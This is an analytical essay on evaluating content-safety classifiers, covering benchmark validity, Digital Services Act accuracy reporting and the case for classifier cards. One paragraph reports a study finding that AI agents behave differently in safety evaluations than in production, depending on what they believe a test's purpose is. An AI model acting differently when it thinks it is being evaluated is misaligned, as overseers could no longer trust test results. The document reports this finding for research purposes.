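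Some test data cannot be made public, such as child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess in most places. In April 2026, Tech Policy Press published a proposal to test classifiers for this material on closed evaluation servers. A trusted organisation, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, would hold verified images. Developers would submit their classifiers and get back results by type of content, demographic group and origin, without seeing an image. This would make competing tools comparable for the first time. The organisation would have to keep adding recent cases for the results to give useful forecasts.

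### Whether benchmark rankings hold in use

A benchmark has predictive validity if results on it predict results in use. To measure this for classifiers, researchers would run several of them on the benchmark and on the same labelled sample of live traffic, then compare the two rankings. They should also check whether the precision forecast from the benchmark is close to the precision measured on the traffic, because a benchmark can rank classifiers correctly even when its forecasts are far off for all of them.

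Such a study needs more than a handful of classifiers. With five, a random ranking has a one in 24 chance of matching the live ranking exactly or with only one pair of neighbours swapped, so a benchmark with no predictive value would sometimes appear to predict the live ranking well.

The Polish guard models provide a little evidence of this kind, because HerBERT-PL-Guard did best on a public dataset while Bielik Guard did best on live prompts. But two guards are too few to establish how often benchmarks mislead.

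In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in real use. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in comparable production situations, so tests can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or incorrect purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. This explanation may not apply to a classifier that only outputs a score, since it has no obvious way to form ideas about a test's purpose. The method still applies because it compares matching decisions in tests and production. OpenAI has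 started to track the gap, and classifier developers could do the same.

Agreement among safety benchmarks is weak evidence that a model is safe, because several benchmarks may measure the same trait. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They found that three underlying traits explained most of the differences between models: strictness of refusal, truthfulness and handling of harm that depends on context.

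The study also found that about ten well-chosen questions can reproduce a model's score on several of the benchmarks, which cuts the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. An evaluator could therefore expose fewer private items. However, ten items cannot measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a benchmark score estimated from fewer questions predicts live performance no better than the full score does.

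### Anthropic's advice on evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) recommends how to design, run and report evaluations of AI models. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. The company uses the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, and it warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

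That warning applies equally to classifiers, but the definition needs to change. One of Anthropic's examples is a person who asks for the right dose of a drug. A model can answer carefully and include the risks, while a classifier can only flag the question or let it pass. A model evaluation tests whether the model did the right thing with a given input. For a classifier, the operator also needs to know how common each kind of input is.

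Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* has more detailed advice for researchers applying to a $5 million grant program on how AI affects users' wellbeing, and much of that advice also applies here.

| Advice for evaluating models | Equivalent for classifiers |
|---|---|
| Measure both harmful answers and needless refusals | Report both recall and the false-positive rate |
| Include cases of different severity and report them separately | Report recall on severe harm separately |
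| Test in the environment the claim is about | Use the product's threshold, message format and conversation length |
| Check automated graders against human experts and report the agreement | Do the same for labels that a model supplied |
| Do not let a model grade itself or its relatives | Do not take reference labels from the classifier's own model family |
| Account for regional slang, coded terms and norms | Report results by language and region |

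The advice on sample size carries over less well. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-message evaluations and at least 100 for complex conversations. But even if a classifier with 90% recall raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless items, its precision at a base rate of 0.1% could be as low as 23%.

The AAIMES Network, a group of public bodies that work on AI measurement, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators publish enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, makes this more concrete with two questions from laboratory science: what did the experiment measure, and which claims does the measurement support? For example, a model that can find errors planted in laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone fix a failed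 experiment. Similarly, finding that a guard caught 84% of the harmful items in one dataset is not enough evidence to claim that it catches 84% of harm.

### What the Digital Services Act leaves open

European law already requires some disclosure. Under Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act, online platforms have to report indicators of the accuracy "and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year, and the largest ones every six months. According to Wei and colleagues, the wording leaves three choices to each platform:

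- *The metric.* The Act does not specify whether accuracy means the share of correct decisions, precision, recall or something else.
- *The reference labels.* The Act covers both illegal content and content that breaks a platform's own terms. A platform's rules are easier for annotators to apply because they already exist in writing, while legal definitions first have to become labelling guidelines.
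- *The test data.* A platform could measure accuracy on all visible content from the reporting period, or only on content that users reported as illegal. Platforms have a particular duty to deal with such reports, but anyone can file one, even maliciously.

Together, these choices can produce widely different figures. Suppose a platform has a million posts, 10,000 of which break its rules, and software removes 6,000 posts, 4,500 of them correctly. The software removes 900 of the 1,000 rule-breaking posts that are also illegal, and 2,400 of the 3,000 rule-breaking posts that users reported. Authors get 120 removals reversed on appeal.

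| Possible "indicator of accuracy" | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions among all posts | 99.3% |
| Removals not reversed on appeal | 98% |
| Recall on illegal posts | 90% |
| Recall on rule-breaking posts that users reported | 80% |
| Precision of removals | 75% |
| Recall on all rule-breaking posts | 45% |

All six figures correctly describe the same software. A platform that published only the first would look excellent, although software that removed nothing would score 99.0% on the same measure. A quarter of removals were wrong, but the appeals figure suggests an error rate of only 2% because most people in the example never appealed.

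Wei and colleagues base their case for precision and recall on the rights that the Act has to balance. Precision falls when a platform wrongly removes posts, which interferes with freedom of expression, and recall falls when it misses hate speech, which leaves the targets without protection from discrimination. The researchers also cite the EU's AI Act, which uses the word "accuracy" too, and the expert guidelines that inspired it. A footnote in those guidelines says that accuracy may not be the best metric for every application and mentions F1, false positives and false negatives as alternatives. This supports a broader reading of "accuracy", but guidelines for another law do not bind a platform that prefers to report a figure such as 99.3% accuracy.

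The simplest fix would be to require platforms to report the number of correct flags, false flags, missed items and correct passes, since readers can calculate every metric from those four. Platforms would still have to describe the sample and the labels. Wei and colleagues wrote when the reporting templates were still a draft, so their criticism applies to the Act's wording and that draft, not to the final templates.

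A single figure for a whole platform can hide large differences. In the researchers' study of six Reddit forums, the upper limits on recall for personal attacks were 10%, 13%, 15%, 18%, 41% and 84%. An average for Reddit would depend mainly on which forums had the most comments. Those limits include removals by volunteer moderators, whereas the Act's requirement covers only automated tools. The researchers suggest extending it to moderation as a whole. Users would then know more about their exposure to harm, but buyers of a classifier would still need separate results for the software.

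In August 2026, the European Commission added Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox to its list of very large platforms, and ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Reddit must therefore report more often. The law's strictest tier now includes an AI assistant, but because ChatGPT is listed as a search engine, it is arguable how much of its moderation the reports must cover.

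The largest services must also publish risk assessments and independent audits. Scott and Jahangir describe these documents as long, legalistic and often hard to understand (*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). Their outlet has built a searchable library of them. The European Commission discussed the separate transparency reports with the largest services and national regulators on December 2, 2026 (*Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

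### The case for classifier cards

Reports under the Act describe a platform's moderation, while a company choosing a classifier needs information about the classifier itself. Developers of AI models commonly provide this in a model card, a short document on a model's intended use, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. To let operators make their own forecasts, a card for a safety classifier would need to include:

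- the number of harmful and harmless test items of each kind and in each language, and how many the classifier flagged at its recommended threshold;
- the policy behind the labels, its date, who applied it and how often they agreed;
- the source and dates of the test data, and the results of any search for overlap with the training data;
- precision and recall on live traffic, with margins of error and a description of the product and sample.

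The first item is what reweighting requires, and OpenAI's note on its moderation model lacks it.

In the April Tech Policy Press article, Mitchell and four others argued for using such cards in child safety. They report that fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for finding new abuse images, and that buyers usually cannot tell how a product works or where it fails. As a result, some teams set thresholds wrongly or give up on the tools. A team that knows its classifier is weak on certain images can send those to human reviewers. Two of the five writers work at ROOST, which would benefit from more openness in the market, but this doesn't affect the strength of their argument.

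OpenAI's card for its classifier of child abuse images, published in November 2026, is a first test of the idea. The card shows that the classifier has lower recall on images of Black children, so operators can now plan for a weakness that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Rodriguez and colleagues also cite research in other areas of image recognition that links greater transparency to reduced racial bias.

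One objection to publishing a card is that it helps people evade the classifier. The April article compares withholding the card to "security through obscurity", or relying on secrecy for protection, which security experts broadly reject because attackers find weaknesses anyway. It recommends several layers of defence, so that getting past one is not enough. This is a good reply for a moderation model that anyone can test through a public service, but a weaker one for a classifier that offenders cannot easily try out, because a published weakness may tell them something new. Developers could publish results for broad categories and give exact thresholds and examples of failures only to vetted operators.

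Developers also object that no standard benchmark exists, so the first company to publish would have imperfect figures and no competitor's figures to compare them with. If every company reasons this way, none will publish. The article recommends documenting whatever tests a developer has run, along with their limits. Closed evaluation servers would help more, because they would test every developer's system on the same images.

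Concerns about liability are harder to answer. A company that publishes a low recall for one group of children gives critics, and perhaps a court, evidence that it knew about the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues reply that hiding a risk does not remove it and that nobody can fix a gap they don't know about. That is a strong argument about what companies ought to do, but it doesn't change their lawyers' incentives. Silence also carries some risk, since a lawsuit can expose internal test results, and a company that knew of a gap and said nothing may look worse than one that disclosed it. A legal duty for every vendor to publish the same figures would do more, because no company would stand out for being candid.
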